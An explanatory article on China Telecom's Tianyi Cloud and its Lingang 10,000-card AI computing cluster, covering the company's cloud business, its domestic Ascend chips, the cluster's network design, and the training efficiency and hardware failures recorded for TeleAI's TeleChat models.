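# China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud: AI computing centers and 10,000-card clusters

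## What is Tianyi Cloud, and what does a 10,000-card cluster do?

China Telecom is one of China's three big state-owned telephone companies, with 439 million mobile and 201 million broadband subscribers at the end of 2025. Its cloud computing business, Tianyi Cloud, rents out computers, storage and software over the network, much as Amazon Web Services does, and in recent years it has added data centers for AI. The best known opened at Lingang in Shanghai in March 2024 and has about 10,000 accelerator cards, the processor boards that do AI calculations. In China such an installation is called a 10,000-card cluster (万卡集群). The industry there calls this kind of capacity intelligent computing (智算) to distinguish it from ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers.

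### The company and its cloud

The central government directly owns the parent company, China Telecommunications Corporation. China Daily's *China Telecommunications Corporation (China Telecom)* (2019) is the company's entry in a directory of such enterprises. The company answers to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as the state's shareholder. A listed subsidiary, China Telecom Corporation Limited, runs the networks and publishes the accounts. Just before the subsidiary's Hong Kong flotation in 2002, the parent held 87.0% of its shares and investment companies from Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang held the rest, according to the prospectus chapter *Substantial Shareholder and Selling Shareholders* (China Telecom, 2002). Share sales since then have reduced the parent's stake, but it still controls the subsidiary.

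China Telecom set up a cloud branch in 2012. Tianyi Cloud in its present form, a company under China Telecom, dates from 1 July 2021, according to the World Internet Conference's *Growth Potential award-winning enterprise* (2026). At a July 2022 meeting on reorganizing central state companies, SASAC described China Telecom as bringing in several of them as investors to build a "national cloud" (国云), according to Tianyi Cloud's *共铸国云 智领未来丨天翼展翅,铸强国之云* (2023). Trivium China's *A cloud over the state* (2022) described the launch that followed as a project of state-owned enterprises, led by China Telecom, with support from the state group China Electronics and backing from SASAC. By May 2024, the business had changed its official English name to "State Cloud", China Daily reported, though it is still called China Telecom Cloud in the English filings.

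Tianyi Cloud's national role does not give it a monopoly. It competes with Alibaba and Huawei, and its rank depends on the measure used. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) called it the country's largest cloud provider by revenue, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, with RMB 113.9 billion in 2024. China Telecom, citing the market researcher IDC, claims only second place in rented public infrastructure. Both can be true, since Tianyi Cloud also sells private and dedicated clouds, which a ranking of public clouds leaves out. The national role does bring an expectation from the company's state owner. In February 2026 SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told central state companies to act as key providers of intelligent computing infrastructure, as reported in China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

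AI is still a small part of what China Telecom sells. Its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports total revenue of RMB 529.6 billion, cloud revenue of RMB 120.7 billion, and "intelligent revenues" of RMB 12.3 billion, about 2.3% of the total. A footnote defines intelligent revenues as including "the revenue from artificial intelligence and intelligent computing services provided to customers". The announcement doesn't show how much of this, if any, is also counted as cloud revenue. It lists cloud, data centers, security and intelligent revenues side by side, and the four add up to RMB 184.1 billion, more than the RMB 147.3 billion reported for the whole digital-services segment. The categories therefore either overlap or include revenue from other segments.

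Later figures cover different categories from the RMB 12.3 billion for 2025, so a growth rate for one can't be applied to another. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* introduced an "Intelligence Business" category, covering computing power, platforms, data, models and applications, with half-year revenue of RMB 31.1 billion. In December 2026 the chairman, Ke Ruiwen, put revenue from "intelligent services" at more than RMB 8 billion for the first ten months, up over 70%, according to Caixin's *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (2026). That implies roughly RMB 4.7 billion in the same months of 2025, too little to be the measure that reached 12.3 billion for that full year.

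China Telecom nonetheless planned to put a larger share of its capital spending into computing power in 2026, raising it from 25% to 35% while cutting total capital spending by 9.2%, to RMB 73 billion. Growth in its cloud revenue had slowed from 67.9% in 2023 to 17.1% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026).

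### Why thousands of cards, and why in one network

Training a large language model means repeating one step many times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then measures the errors, calculates how to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reduce them, and makes those changes. This takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A card running nonstop at 320 trillion operations a second would take nearly 600 years to do this, while 10,000 such cards would take about three weeks.

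A single card could not hold the model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its correction and the running averages that steady the updates. The example model therefore needs 1.6 terabytes. A typical card of the kind Huawei sold when Lingang opened has 64 gigabytes, so these values alone fill at least 25 cards.

Engineers therefore split the model across a group of cards, which must pass intermediate results to one another many times within every step. They set up many such groups, each with a copy of the model, and give each group different text. At the end of the step, the groups average their corrections so that they all continue with the same model. In the standard method, no group can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

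Cards can exchange corrections faster within one network than across many sites. For the example model, one set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second long-distance line needs 16 seconds to carry it, while a training step on a large cluster may last only a few seconds. Inside one data center, every card has its own fast link, so the load is divided among thousands of links.

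More lines would carry more data but would not reduce the delay caused by distance. Tianyi Cloud's delay between its Guizhou campus and Beijing, about 2,200 kilometers apart, is under 20 milliseconds, and China Telecom now claims under 12 milliseconds among eight major national hubs. Signals between cards in one hall take microseconds. If a 100-layer model were split across hubs so that each layer needed four exchanges per step, a 12-millisecond delay would add almost five seconds to every step.

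Scattered cards are still useful because answering users' questions with a finished model takes only a few cards at a time, as does much small-scale training. China Telecom's Xirang platform handles this kind of work by finding free capacity across many sites and owners and sending jobs there. China Telecom says the platform supported more than 20 types of chip by mid-2026. Sending a job to whichever site has room is different from making distant sites work together on one job. Researchers have done the second by having the sites exchange corrections less often, but the number of cards on a scheduling platform doesn't show that those cards can work together this way.

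A 10,000-card cluster depends on networking and repair as much as on buying cards, because breakdowns are frequent at that size. If each card fails on average once in five years, the cluster has a failure every four to five hours, and in a tightly coupled job one failed card can stop all the others. Operators save the model's state at intervals, replace the faulty part and resume from the last saved copy.

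China Telecom's recent orders reflect the importance of the network between cards. In November 2026 it opened a tender for 5,248 AI servers in "supernodes", which connect many cards through links much faster than an ordinary data-center network. Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采 运营商加码智算投资* (2026) reports a price cap of RMB 25.8 billion, or up to about RMB 4.9 million per server, including supporting equipment.

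### Why Chinese cards

Until 2022, Nvidia's chips were the natural choice for a training cluster. In October of that year, the United States began requiring export licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, which in practice shut out Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, but in October 2023 the United States extended the rules to those too. Huawei's Ascend NPUs (neural processing units) were the main alternative, but Huawei had been under American sanctions since 2019, and these limited where it could have the chips made.

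Chinese policy also encouraged less reliance on foreign suppliers. This was already a concern for the national cloud, and Tianyi Cloud describes working with China Electronics and Tsinghua University to gradually replace key foreign chips and equipment. Local governments have since set targets. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025) calls for 200 EFLOPS (exaflops) of intelligent computing in the city by 2027, with over 70% of it "self-controllable" (自主可控), a term the plan does not define. The more common label, "domestic" (国产), means that a Chinese company designed the product, but a domestic card may still contain foreign memory or be made in a foreign factory.

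Shanghai's figure is a city target that doesn't oblige any company to buy anything, so the state carriers' purchases are better evidence of the direction they have taken. When China Mobile, the largest of them, ordered supernodes totaling 20,480 cards in autumn 2026, all five shortlisted suppliers were server makers from the domestic-chip ecosystem, according to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). Three of the five had also made the shortlist for the larger lot of a China Telecom tender in June, for 40,000 high-performance servers, although that tender was not specifically for AI. China Telecom has also invested in Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese designers of AI processors.

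### What an exaflop counts

Chinese companies and ministries report computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. For AI hardware, the figure is normally a theoretical peak, the speed at which the circuits could run if data always arrived on time.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, each number has. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps about three decimal digits of precision, which is enough for most of the work in training. FP8 uses half as many bits and is much less precise. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so halving the number of bits usually lets a chip process about twice as many numbers per second. Using the same amount of power, an Nvidia H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about 1,980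 trillion in FP8.

Halving every low-precision figure would not make the figures comparable, because the ratio between formats differs from chip to chip and some chips have no fast circuits for a given format. Some makers also quote a doubled peak that holds only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. National totals have a similar problem. China Daily puts China's computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. Adding AI cards to general servers makes sense only if both are expressed in the same number format, and the article does not name one.

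With the format fixed, converting cards into EFLOPS is a single multiplication. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019 with a peak of 256 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 256 teraflops. Its successor, the Ascend 910B, comes in several versions, and published FP16 figures run from about 280 to about 400 teraflops. The one most often quoted is 320:

10,000 cards × 320 × 10¹² operations per second = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ = 3.2 EFLOPS

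Ten thousand cards of this generation total between 2.8 and 4 EFLOPS. A much higher figure means that the cluster has faster cards or more of them, or that the figure is for a lower-precision format. The 910B, for example, is usually rated at 640 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit integer format INT8, so 10,000 of them total 6.4 quintillion operations per second.

No training run reaches the peak, because cards spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the peak used for the arithmetic that training strictly requires, the six operations per parameter per token. Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. At 40%, the 3.2 EFLOPS cluster delivers about 1.3 EFLOPS, and the run that would take three weeks at peak takes 54 days.

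## What was opened at Lingang in 2024?

On 22 March 2024 China Telecom opened a single pool of about 10,000 domestic accelerator cards at Lingang, a development zone at the southeastern tip of Shanghai. The pool was the first part of a 15,000-card center, and the company had far larger plans for the site. China Telecom did not name the maker of the cards, but a technical report its researchers published in 2025 strongly suggests that Huawei made them.

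### The site, from 2021 to the second phase

China Telecom set up a subsidiary in 2021 to build and run a data center park at Lingang, according to *为临港注入数字化发展新动力* (2024), a feature in the Shanghai daily Wen Hui Bao. In 2023 the company announced a plan for 40,000 high-power racks there for AI and supercomputing. The South China Morning Post's *China Telecom plans huge computing centre in Shanghai's hi-tech zone* reported that the company gave no budget and that the site's main purpose was to support the development of Chinese GPUs. China Telecom Americas' *Elevating Shanghai's AI Ecosystem* described the deployment of the 40,000 racks as already under way.

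The proposal that reached the city's planners that year was much smaller. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) listed proposed data centers that met its construction guidelines, and the Lingang subsidiary's entry was for 3,000 standard racks with a design power of 18 megawatts, or 6 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, 40,000 racks would need 240 megawatts, and high-power racks would need more. The entry covered only one stage of the first phase, so it doesn't show that the company had cut its plan. Eighteen megawatts would also be enough for 10,000 cards, since 1,250 eight-card servers would draw 12.5 megawatts even at 10 kilowatts each.

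China Telecom formally launched the park in September 2023, with plans to develop about 20 hectares in three phases. By August 2024, it planned to install 100,000 cards in the first phase for training and running models and rendering graphics.

The cluster was first mentioned publicly on 22 January 2024, at an event that Shanghai Telecom, the company's local branch, held with the city's Xuhui District. This was almost certainly the Lingang cluster, because Wen Hui Bao's feature includes the January launch in its account of the Lingang site and describes the same "magic cube" layout that Tianyi Cloud announced in March. However, the official account, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024), doesn't mention Lingang, and Xuhui is in the city center, roughly 60 kilometers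 away.

Xuhui district mattered for its customers, because it has a hub for startups that build large models. Wen Hui Bao reported in October 2024 that Shanghai Telecom had linked the hub to the Lingang center by an optical connection with a delay of one millisecond. That figure is plausible, since light takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel through 60 kilometers of fiber.

"Started construction" probably refers to installing equipment in existing halls, because the pool opened only two months later, too soon for the project to have broken ground in January. Tianyi Cloud also dates what appears to be the same project to the year before, calling it the "2023 intelligent computing resource pool Shanghai node".

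The second phase comes closer to the scale of the 2023 plan. China Telecom began building it on 8 December 2025, with a budget of RMB 25 billion, an area of 350,000 square meters and a capacity of 290 megawatts, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *China Telecom launches Phase II of its Lin-gang data center* (2025). The first part of this phase covers 49,000 square meters, about a seventh of the total.

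It is unclear how much of the second phase will be used to train AI models. In December 2025 the zone's administration mentioned AI training, an international communications gateway and core nodes for Tianyi Cloud. A few months later, in *Lin-gang powers Shanghai's push to become computing hub*, it expected the new phase to raise the share of supercomputing and mainly serve weather forecasting, aerospace and research institutions. The RMB 25 billion budget is also modest for a site of this size if it has to cover AI hardware as well as buildings. It is slightly less than the price cap on the 5,248 AI servers alone in China Telecom's November 2026 tender.

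### A pool of 10,000 in a center for 15,000

Tianyi Cloud delivered a single pool of 10,000 cards and put it into commercial operation on 22 March 2024, according to its announcement, *全国首个国产单池万卡液冷算力集群正式启用* (2024). The pool is part of a public computing center for 15,000 cards, which the company began work on early that year and called the largest run by any carrier in China. The company gave no date for the other 5,000 cards. It also gave no exact count for the pool, and the Chinese industry uses "10,000-card" as much for a class of cluster as for a number.

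Eight partners signed up as the first users. Wen Hui Bao named four of them in May 2024: the Shanghai AI Research Institute, the model developers MiniMax and Baichuan, and the speech-technology company AISpeech. Tianyi Cloud did not disclose how many cards any of them rented or what they planned to run.

It also left out the chip maker, the price and any measured speed. It described several technical indicators as leading the field but named none of them. Its closest statement to a performance claim was that the pool could meet the demands of training models with a trillion parameters. About 250 cards can hold such a model in memory, so a pool of this size can fit one easily.

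Training time is the harder limit. The 54-day run for a 100-billion-parameter model would take about a year and a half for a one-trillion-parameter model trained on the same text. The claim is realistic mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

### The announced design

Tianyi Cloud called the layout a "magic cube" (魔方, the Chinese name for a Rubik's Cube), with the network in the middle and the computing arranged in layers. The announcement included no floor plan, but cable length is a likely reason for the arrangement. A pool this size has more than a thousand servers, and each needs a fast path to all the others. Putting the switches in the middle of the building instead of at one end shortens the longest cables, which allows cheaper optical parts. The shorter cables save little time, since light crosses 100 meters of fiber in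 half a microsecond.

The servers sit in liquid-cooled modules, or "DC pods", that combine the cooling with the rest of the data center's equipment. Liquid carries away far more heat than the same volume of air, so the operator can pack cards more closely and spend less electricity on fans. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. Tianyi Cloud put the pods' PUE at as low as 1.12 in *创新实践能力再获认可* (2024), which means a cluster drawing 10 megawatts needs another 1.2 megawatts for cooling and power losses. This is the best case for the pod design, and the yearly average at Lingang could well be higher.

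Three software platforms run on Tianyi Cloud's operating system, TeleCloudOS 4.0. Customers use Huiju (慧聚) to train, adjust and run models, according to Tianyi Cloud's *天翼云亮相2024 MWC上海* (2024). Underneath, Yunxiao (云骁) manages the cards, storage and network as one cluster and detects faults automatically. Xirang links the pool with other capacity in Shanghai. Yunxiao works with several makes of Chinese chip, so its use doesn't reveal which chips are in the pool.

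### Identifying the chips

The best evidence about the hardware comes from *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team, from China Telecom's AI research institute, TeleAI, had trained an earlier language model on 640 Nvidia A100s. For TeleChat2, they used a Huawei Atlas 900 A2 cluster with about 8,000 Ascend NPUs at what they call CTYun's Shanghai compute center. The Atlas 900 A2 belongs to the Ascend 910B generation.

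A Tianyi Cloud cluster in Shanghai with 8,000 NPUs is very likely the Lingang pool, but this is an inference because the paper describing the cluster doesn't mention Lingang. China Telecom's 2024 sustainability report lists two 10,000-card pools, one in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region and one in the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Shanghai. The other pools it lists had about 1,000 cards each, so the match is wrong only if the company built another large pool in Shanghai and left it out of the report.

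China Telecom's purchases fit this conclusion but don't prove it. In August 2023 it opened a tender for 4,175 training servers, 1,977 of them with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, according to the broker's note *AI 服务器需求爆发，国产上行通道打开* (2023). Huawei's Ascend training servers use Kunpeng processors, and at eight cards each, the 1,977 servers would hold about 15,800 cards. But the tender was for the whole company, so some of the servers may have gone to Beijing or elsewhere.

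It is less certain that every card in the pool is an Ascend. TeleAI may have had access only to the 8,000 NPUs. The larger center may also contain cards from other makers, since Wen Hui Bao also describes the site as a joint base for innovation in domestic GPUs.

If the two clusters are the same, Wang and colleagues also supply many of the network details missing from the announcement. Each server holds eight NPUs connected by Huawei's HCCS chip-to-chip links, so cards that exchange data most often can do so within the server. Traffic between servers travels over 200-gigabit Ethernet (200GE) using RoCE, which lets one card write directly into another's memory without involving the servers' main processors.

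The switches form a two-layer Clos network. Servers plug into "leaf" switches, and every leaf connects to all the "spine" switches, so data sent between two servers crosses at most three switches. Each leaf has as much bandwidth to the spines as to its servers, so in principle every server can send at full speed at once.

The number of ports on each switch limits the size of a network of this kind. If every switch has 128 ports, each leaf can use 64 for cards and 64 for spines, and each spine can connect to 128 leaves. The maximum is then 128 × 64 = 8,192 cards, close to the number TeleAI used, although Wang and colleagues don't give the port counts. A pool of 10,000 cards would need either a third layer of switches or spines with more ports, which the largest switches have.

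Equal bandwidth does not prevent congestion. Ordinary switches assign each data stream to a link using a fixed calculation on its addresses, which works well for thousands of small streams. Training produces fewer, much larger streams, and two can end up on the same link while another link is idle. The whole job then waits for the slow transfers. The Shanghai cluster uses software called network-side load balancing to spread the streams out.

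A shared file system gives every server access to the same files, such as training text and saved copies of the model. It connects to the main network through paired 100-gigabit links. A saved copy of TeleAI's 115-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.6 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, and one pair of links could transfer it in a little over a minute.

### Competing claims to be first

In March 2024, Tianyi Cloud claimed the first domestic, single-pool, liquid-cooled 10,000-card cluster in China to enter formal operation. At least some of those qualifiers were necessary, because in October 2023 the AI company iFlytek and Huawei had already announced Feixing-1, a domestic computing platform that they also described as having 10,000 cards.

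Other clusters have since been described as firsts of some kind. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* covers one in Shenzhen, and Tom's Hardware's *China's first natively built supercomputer goes online* covers another China Telecom cluster, in Wuhan. The newest is the Dawning 8000, which the server maker Sugon exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

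| Cluster | What it claims to be the first of in China | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lingang | Domestic, single-pool, liquid-cooled 10,000-card cluster in formal operation | Liquid cooling, a single pool, and being open for business |
| Wuhan | Supercomputer made entirely with Chinese components and technology | The origin of every component, whatever the card count |
| Shenzhen | 10,000-card cluster with a fully domestic technology stack | Chinese networking, storage and software as well as chips |
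| Dawning 8000 | Domestically produced 100,000-card cluster | Size |

The Shenzhen claim is hard to reconcile with Tianyi Cloud's earlier claim, made in 2024, that the Lingang center was fully domestic (全国产化). Both can be right only if Lingang used foreign technology in some part where Shenzhen did not. DIGITIMES Asia lists Chinese suppliers for Shenzhen's processors, memory, storage and power equipment, but the two centers cannot be compared without a similar list for Lingang.

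Shenzhen's cluster is also much more powerful. It opened on 26 March 2026 with about 14,000 Ascend 910C cards and a stated total of 14,000P (14 EFLOPS), including 11 EFLOPS from the new second phase. The 910C is usually rated at about 780 teraflops in FP16, so 14,000 of them supply about 10.9 EFLOPS. The card count therefore probably covers only the second phase, with the first phase supplying the remaining 3 EFLOPS.

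Tianyi Cloud has been inconsistent about which of its clusters came first. In July 2024, its *2024年世界人工智能大会隆重召开* (2024) listed Shanghai and then Beijing as the two earliest domestic, fully liquid-cooled, single-cluster public centers to go into real production. In November, its *中国公有云IaaS市场第三* (2024) listed Beijing as the country's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card pool and Shanghai as the second. The November order may only follow the custom of naming the capital first, but taken literally it contradicts the March announcement.

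Another Shanghai center, in Songjiang District, has a similar but looser claim. Zhuang, in *Inside Shanghai's "10,000-GPU clusters"*, describes it as among the first in the country with a 10,000-GPU cluster. By the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters of that size.

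## What has been trained on the Shanghai cluster, and how well did it run?

China Telecom's TeleAI institute trained its TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 language models on the Shanghai cluster, which is very likely the Lingang pool. In the runs TeleAI measured, the cards did useful arithmetic at about a third of their theoretical peak rate, a slightly lower share than Meta reported for Nvidia's H100s. TeleAI also published a list of hardware failures, but the list is inconsistent with the average time between failures given alongside it. In December 2025, TeleAI described TeleChat3, a larger model with more than a trillion parameters, which it trained on 8,192 Ascend devices at a site it didn't name.

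### "Tens of thousands" of chips

In September 2024 TeleAI announced that it had trained two models entirely on Chinese chips. One was TeleChat2-115B, a 115-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. The other was an unnamed model with one trillion parameters. Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips* reports that the institute put the number of chips in the tens of thousands. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* gives the same figure, based on the same statement.

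Wang and colleagues' July 2025 technical report gives a smaller number, 8,000 Ascend NPUs. The most likely reason for the difference is translation. China Telecom's Chinese annual report for 2024 calls the company's largest pools 万卡池, where 万 means ten thousand and 卡 means card. Chinese nouns have no plural ending, so a translator could easily turn "ten-thousand-card" into "tens of thousands of cards". Its *Sustainability Report 2024* translates the same phrase as "10,000-GPU pools". The number there is correct, although Ascend NPUs aren't GPUs. A Chinese journal article, *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, even uses 万卡 for a system of 18,432 NPUs.

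Alternatively, the September number may have been a total for both models. If the unnamed model ran on the company's Beijing pool, the two jobs together could have used nearly 20,000 cards. For TeleChat2-115B alone, 8,000 is the better figure because it comes from the engineers who trained it.

TeleAI did not name the chip maker in its statement. According to Slashdot's *China Trained a 1-Trillion-Parameter LLM Using Only Domestic Chips*, The Register found a hint on the project's GitHub page, which mentioned compatibility with Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 training server. Compatibility alone is weak evidence, since a model can run on hardware that wasn't used to train it. On the model's Chinese description page, *星辰语义大模型 TeleChat2*, TeleAI says the model was trained with domestic computing power and a domestic software framework. Wang and colleagues later identified the hardware as Huawei's Ascend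 NPUs and the framework as Huawei's MindSpore.

### How much of the peak TeleChat2 used

TeleAI trained its first TeleChat model on 3 trillion tokens of text and TeleChat2 on 10 trillion. The 640 Nvidia A100s that trained the first model would have needed more than two and a half years to train TeleChat2-115B, even at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40%.

Wang and colleagues give the MFU for three layouts that used sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The last column below is an estimate calculated from their layouts with the standard formula for idle time.

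| Cards | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy in each step | Tokens per step | MFU | Estimated idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 16 | 1 million | 36.3% | 30% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 8 | 4 million | 33.8% | 30% |
| 6,144 | 96 | 8 | 6 million | 34.1% | 23% |

Each copy of the model occupied 64 cards. The engineers divided its 96 layers into eight stages and spread each stage over eight cards, the number in one server. Text passes through the stages in order, so the last stage is idle until the first sequence reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. This idle time, called a pipeline bubble, takes up a smaller share of each training step when more sequences go through.

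Adding cards makes the bubble worse because each batch of text is split among more copies of the model. Very large batches tend to make the finished model worse, so TeleAI aimed to keep the batch between 4 million and 8 million tokens in early training. As a result, each copy got half as many sequences per step on 4,096 cards as on 512.

TeleAI compensated with virtual pipeline parallelism, which gives each stage two or three thinner slices from different parts of the model instead of one block of adjacent layers. Work then reaches the last stage sooner. If the software sends one sequence through at a time, two slices per stage bring the idle share on 4,096 cards back to 30%, the same as in the smallest layout, and three slices cut it to 23% on 6,144 cards. That cut alone should have raised the MFU by about a tenth, to over 37%, but the measured gain was only 0.3 percentage points. Communication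 probably cancelled most of the benefit, since every extra slice requires more transfers between cards.

The growing batch also helped keep MFU nearly level. Between 4,096 and 6,144 cards, the batch grew in proportion to the number of cards, so each card still processed the same amount of text per step. That could continue only until the batch reached its limit of 8 million tokens, at about 8,000 cards. A single job on all 10,000 cards would need a larger batch or would give each card less text per step. Wang and colleagues report no MFU above 6,144 cards.

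They also tested much longer sequences, of about 128,000 tokens, and reached 34.5% on 4,096 cards. The intermediate results for a sequence that long take up a lot of memory, so the software split each sequence into 16 parts and gave them to different groups of cards.

Meta's utilization of 38 to 43% for Llama 3 was only slightly higher. The difference in actual speed per card is larger, because an H100 has about three times the peak of an Ascend 910B. If the Ascend cards peak at 300 teraflops, TeleAI got about 100 teraflops of useful work from each, while Meta got roughly 400 from each H100.

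### An estimate of the training time

The 115-billion-parameter model's listed batch size, 6 million tokens, matches the 6,144-card layout, so TeleAI probably used that layout for most of the training. That is enough to estimate how long the run took, at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 115 × 10⁹ parameters × 10 × 10¹² tokens = 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations

6,144 cards × 300 × 10¹² operations per second × 34.1% = 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

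6.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 11 million seconds, or about 127 days

The 300 teraflops figure is an assumption, since Wang and colleagues do not give the cards' peak speed. The run would take 136 days at 280 teraflops and 95 days at 400. All these time estimates exclude stoppages and the later stages of training.

A training time of about four months is consistent with the dates, since the Lingang pool opened in March 2024 and TeleAI announced the finished model six months later. The 35-billion-parameter version, trained on the same amount of text, could have run at the same time on the roughly 1,900 remaining cards.

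The unnamed trillion-parameter model is harder to fit in. If it used all its parameters for every token, all 8,000 cards could have trained it on only about 0.7 trillion tokens in two months, less than a tenth of what TeleChat2 received. More likely, it was a mixture-of-experts model, or TeleAI trained it elsewhere or on much less text. Wang and colleagues do not describe a model of that size.

In its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, published in March 2025, China Telecom nevertheless made the broader claim that it had built China's first "fully homegrown trillion-parameter foundational large model system". It described the system as covering all sizes and types of data, so the phrase refers to a family of models, and it isn't clear how many of them reach a trillion parameters.

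### What broke, and how often

Wang and colleagues list 184 hardware failures during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. The largest group, with 57 failures or nearly a third, is "others". Optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light for the fiber links, account for 36. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor on each card, accounts for 33. Ordinary memory and the data processing units that handle network and storage traffic had 14 failures each. They list only eight under the AI processor or its cores.

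The report also gives a mean time between failures of 4 days for "core cluster hardware". This figure must count something other than the 184 failures, because at that rate they would have taken about two years, and the Lingang pool had been open for only 16 months when the report came out. If pretraining took about four months, the 184 failures averaged one every 17 hours.

An average of 4 days would also be implausibly good if it covered every fault. On 6,144 cards, it would mean that each card, with its share of the servers and network, failed once in 67 years. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per card, a 6,144-card job would stop about every eight hours.

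The 4-day figure probably leaves out the early months as well as the less central parts, because Wang and colleagues present it as a result of their repairs. They had sped up saving and reloading the model, checked software versions in advance, inspected the memory and optical modules more closely, and tightened the rules for replacing parts. Inspections may also have caught some of the 184 faults before they stopped any training.

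The longest unbroken training session lasted 288 hours, or 12 days. The longest gap between core hardware failures was 21 days, so something else must have interrupted training during that gap, such as a software fault, a planned restart or the failure of a less central part. Weekly uptime stayed above 99%, or less than two hours of downtime a week. But a cluster can count as available while a job reloads its last saved copy, so uptime is a poor measure of how much training time was lost.

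The engineers still lacked good diagnostic tools. They had trouble interpreting error codes and finding the server where a problem started, and they couldn't properly monitor how full or how fast the shared storage was. These gaps are serious in a tightly coupled job, because one broken part can cause errors on many healthy servers. They may also help explain why so many failures were classified as "others".

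### TeleChat3 and the power-saving fault

In December 2025, TeleAI published *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes three mixture-of-experts models, the largest with 1,119 billion parameters. Each layer of the largest model has 384 specialized sub-networks, or experts, and the model sends every token to eight of them and to one expert that all tokens share. The published dimensions imply that the model uses about 36 billion parameters for each token. It therefore needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as TeleChat2-115B, despite having almost ten times as many parameters.

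China Telecom trained the largest model on 8,192 Ascend devices, but the report does not name the site. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* identifies the chips as Ascend 910Bs, the same generation as the Shanghai cluster. The network also matches Shanghai's, with HCCS links inside each server and RoCE between servers. Shanghai is a reasonable guess, but the Beijing pool would match just as well if China Telecom built it to the same Huawei design.

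Using experts reduces computation but adds communication, because a token's experts may be on other servers. At first, all the cards in a group exchanged data directly, which sent duplicates over the slower links between servers. The engineers then had each server collect the data from the others, discard what its own experts don't need, and distribute the rest over its internal links. With experts spread over 16 devices, this made training about 15% faster.

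A power-saving feature caused a bigger loss. Ascend chips lower their clock speed when their calculations are consistently very short, which the feature treats as a sign of a light workload. Sending tokens to experts and collecting the results involves many such calculations, so the chips slowed down during training. Changing the threshold in the firmware raised throughput by 25 to 30% on jobs with 4,096 devices.

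Smaller gains came from the ordinary processors that manage each server. Monitoring programs had been competing with the training software for these processors, and reserving some of them for training improved throughput by 10 to 15% on large jobs. These percentages can't be added up, because the engineers measured them on different jobs.

Liu and colleagues report "high" MFU and nearly linear scaling, but they give no MFU figure and compare step times only on 4,096 devices. Their middle model, with 438 billion parameters, took 40 seconds per training step on 4,096 devices, and an example elsewhere in the report uses 16,384 sequences per step. If both figures describe the same setup and each card peaks at 300 teraflops, the MFU was roughly 20% with 4,096-token sequences or 40% with 8,192-token ones. Liu and colleagues don't say which length they used for this job, so its MFU could be well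 below TeleChat2's or somewhat above it.

Many of the people who wrote the report work for Huawei, and Huawei engineers also helped with TeleChat2. A customer renting part of the cluster could not normally rewrite the chips' firmware, so other customers may get less out of the hardware than TeleAI did with Huawei's support.

### What the models' scores can show

In TeleAI's own tests, T1-115B scored 94.0 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 90.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 97.2 for DeepSeek-R1. The text of Wang and colleagues' report on these tests has at least one mistake. It attributes results to TeleChat2.5-35B that the accompanying table lists for T1-35B.

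The European Open Source AI Index's *TeleChat* is an outside assessment of the models' openness, not their quality. It found that the finished model's weights (its trained parameters) can be downloaded, but the training data is undocumented and the base model, the version before fine-tuning, is unavailable. Outsiders can therefore test the finished model but can't repeat the training to check how much computing it needed.

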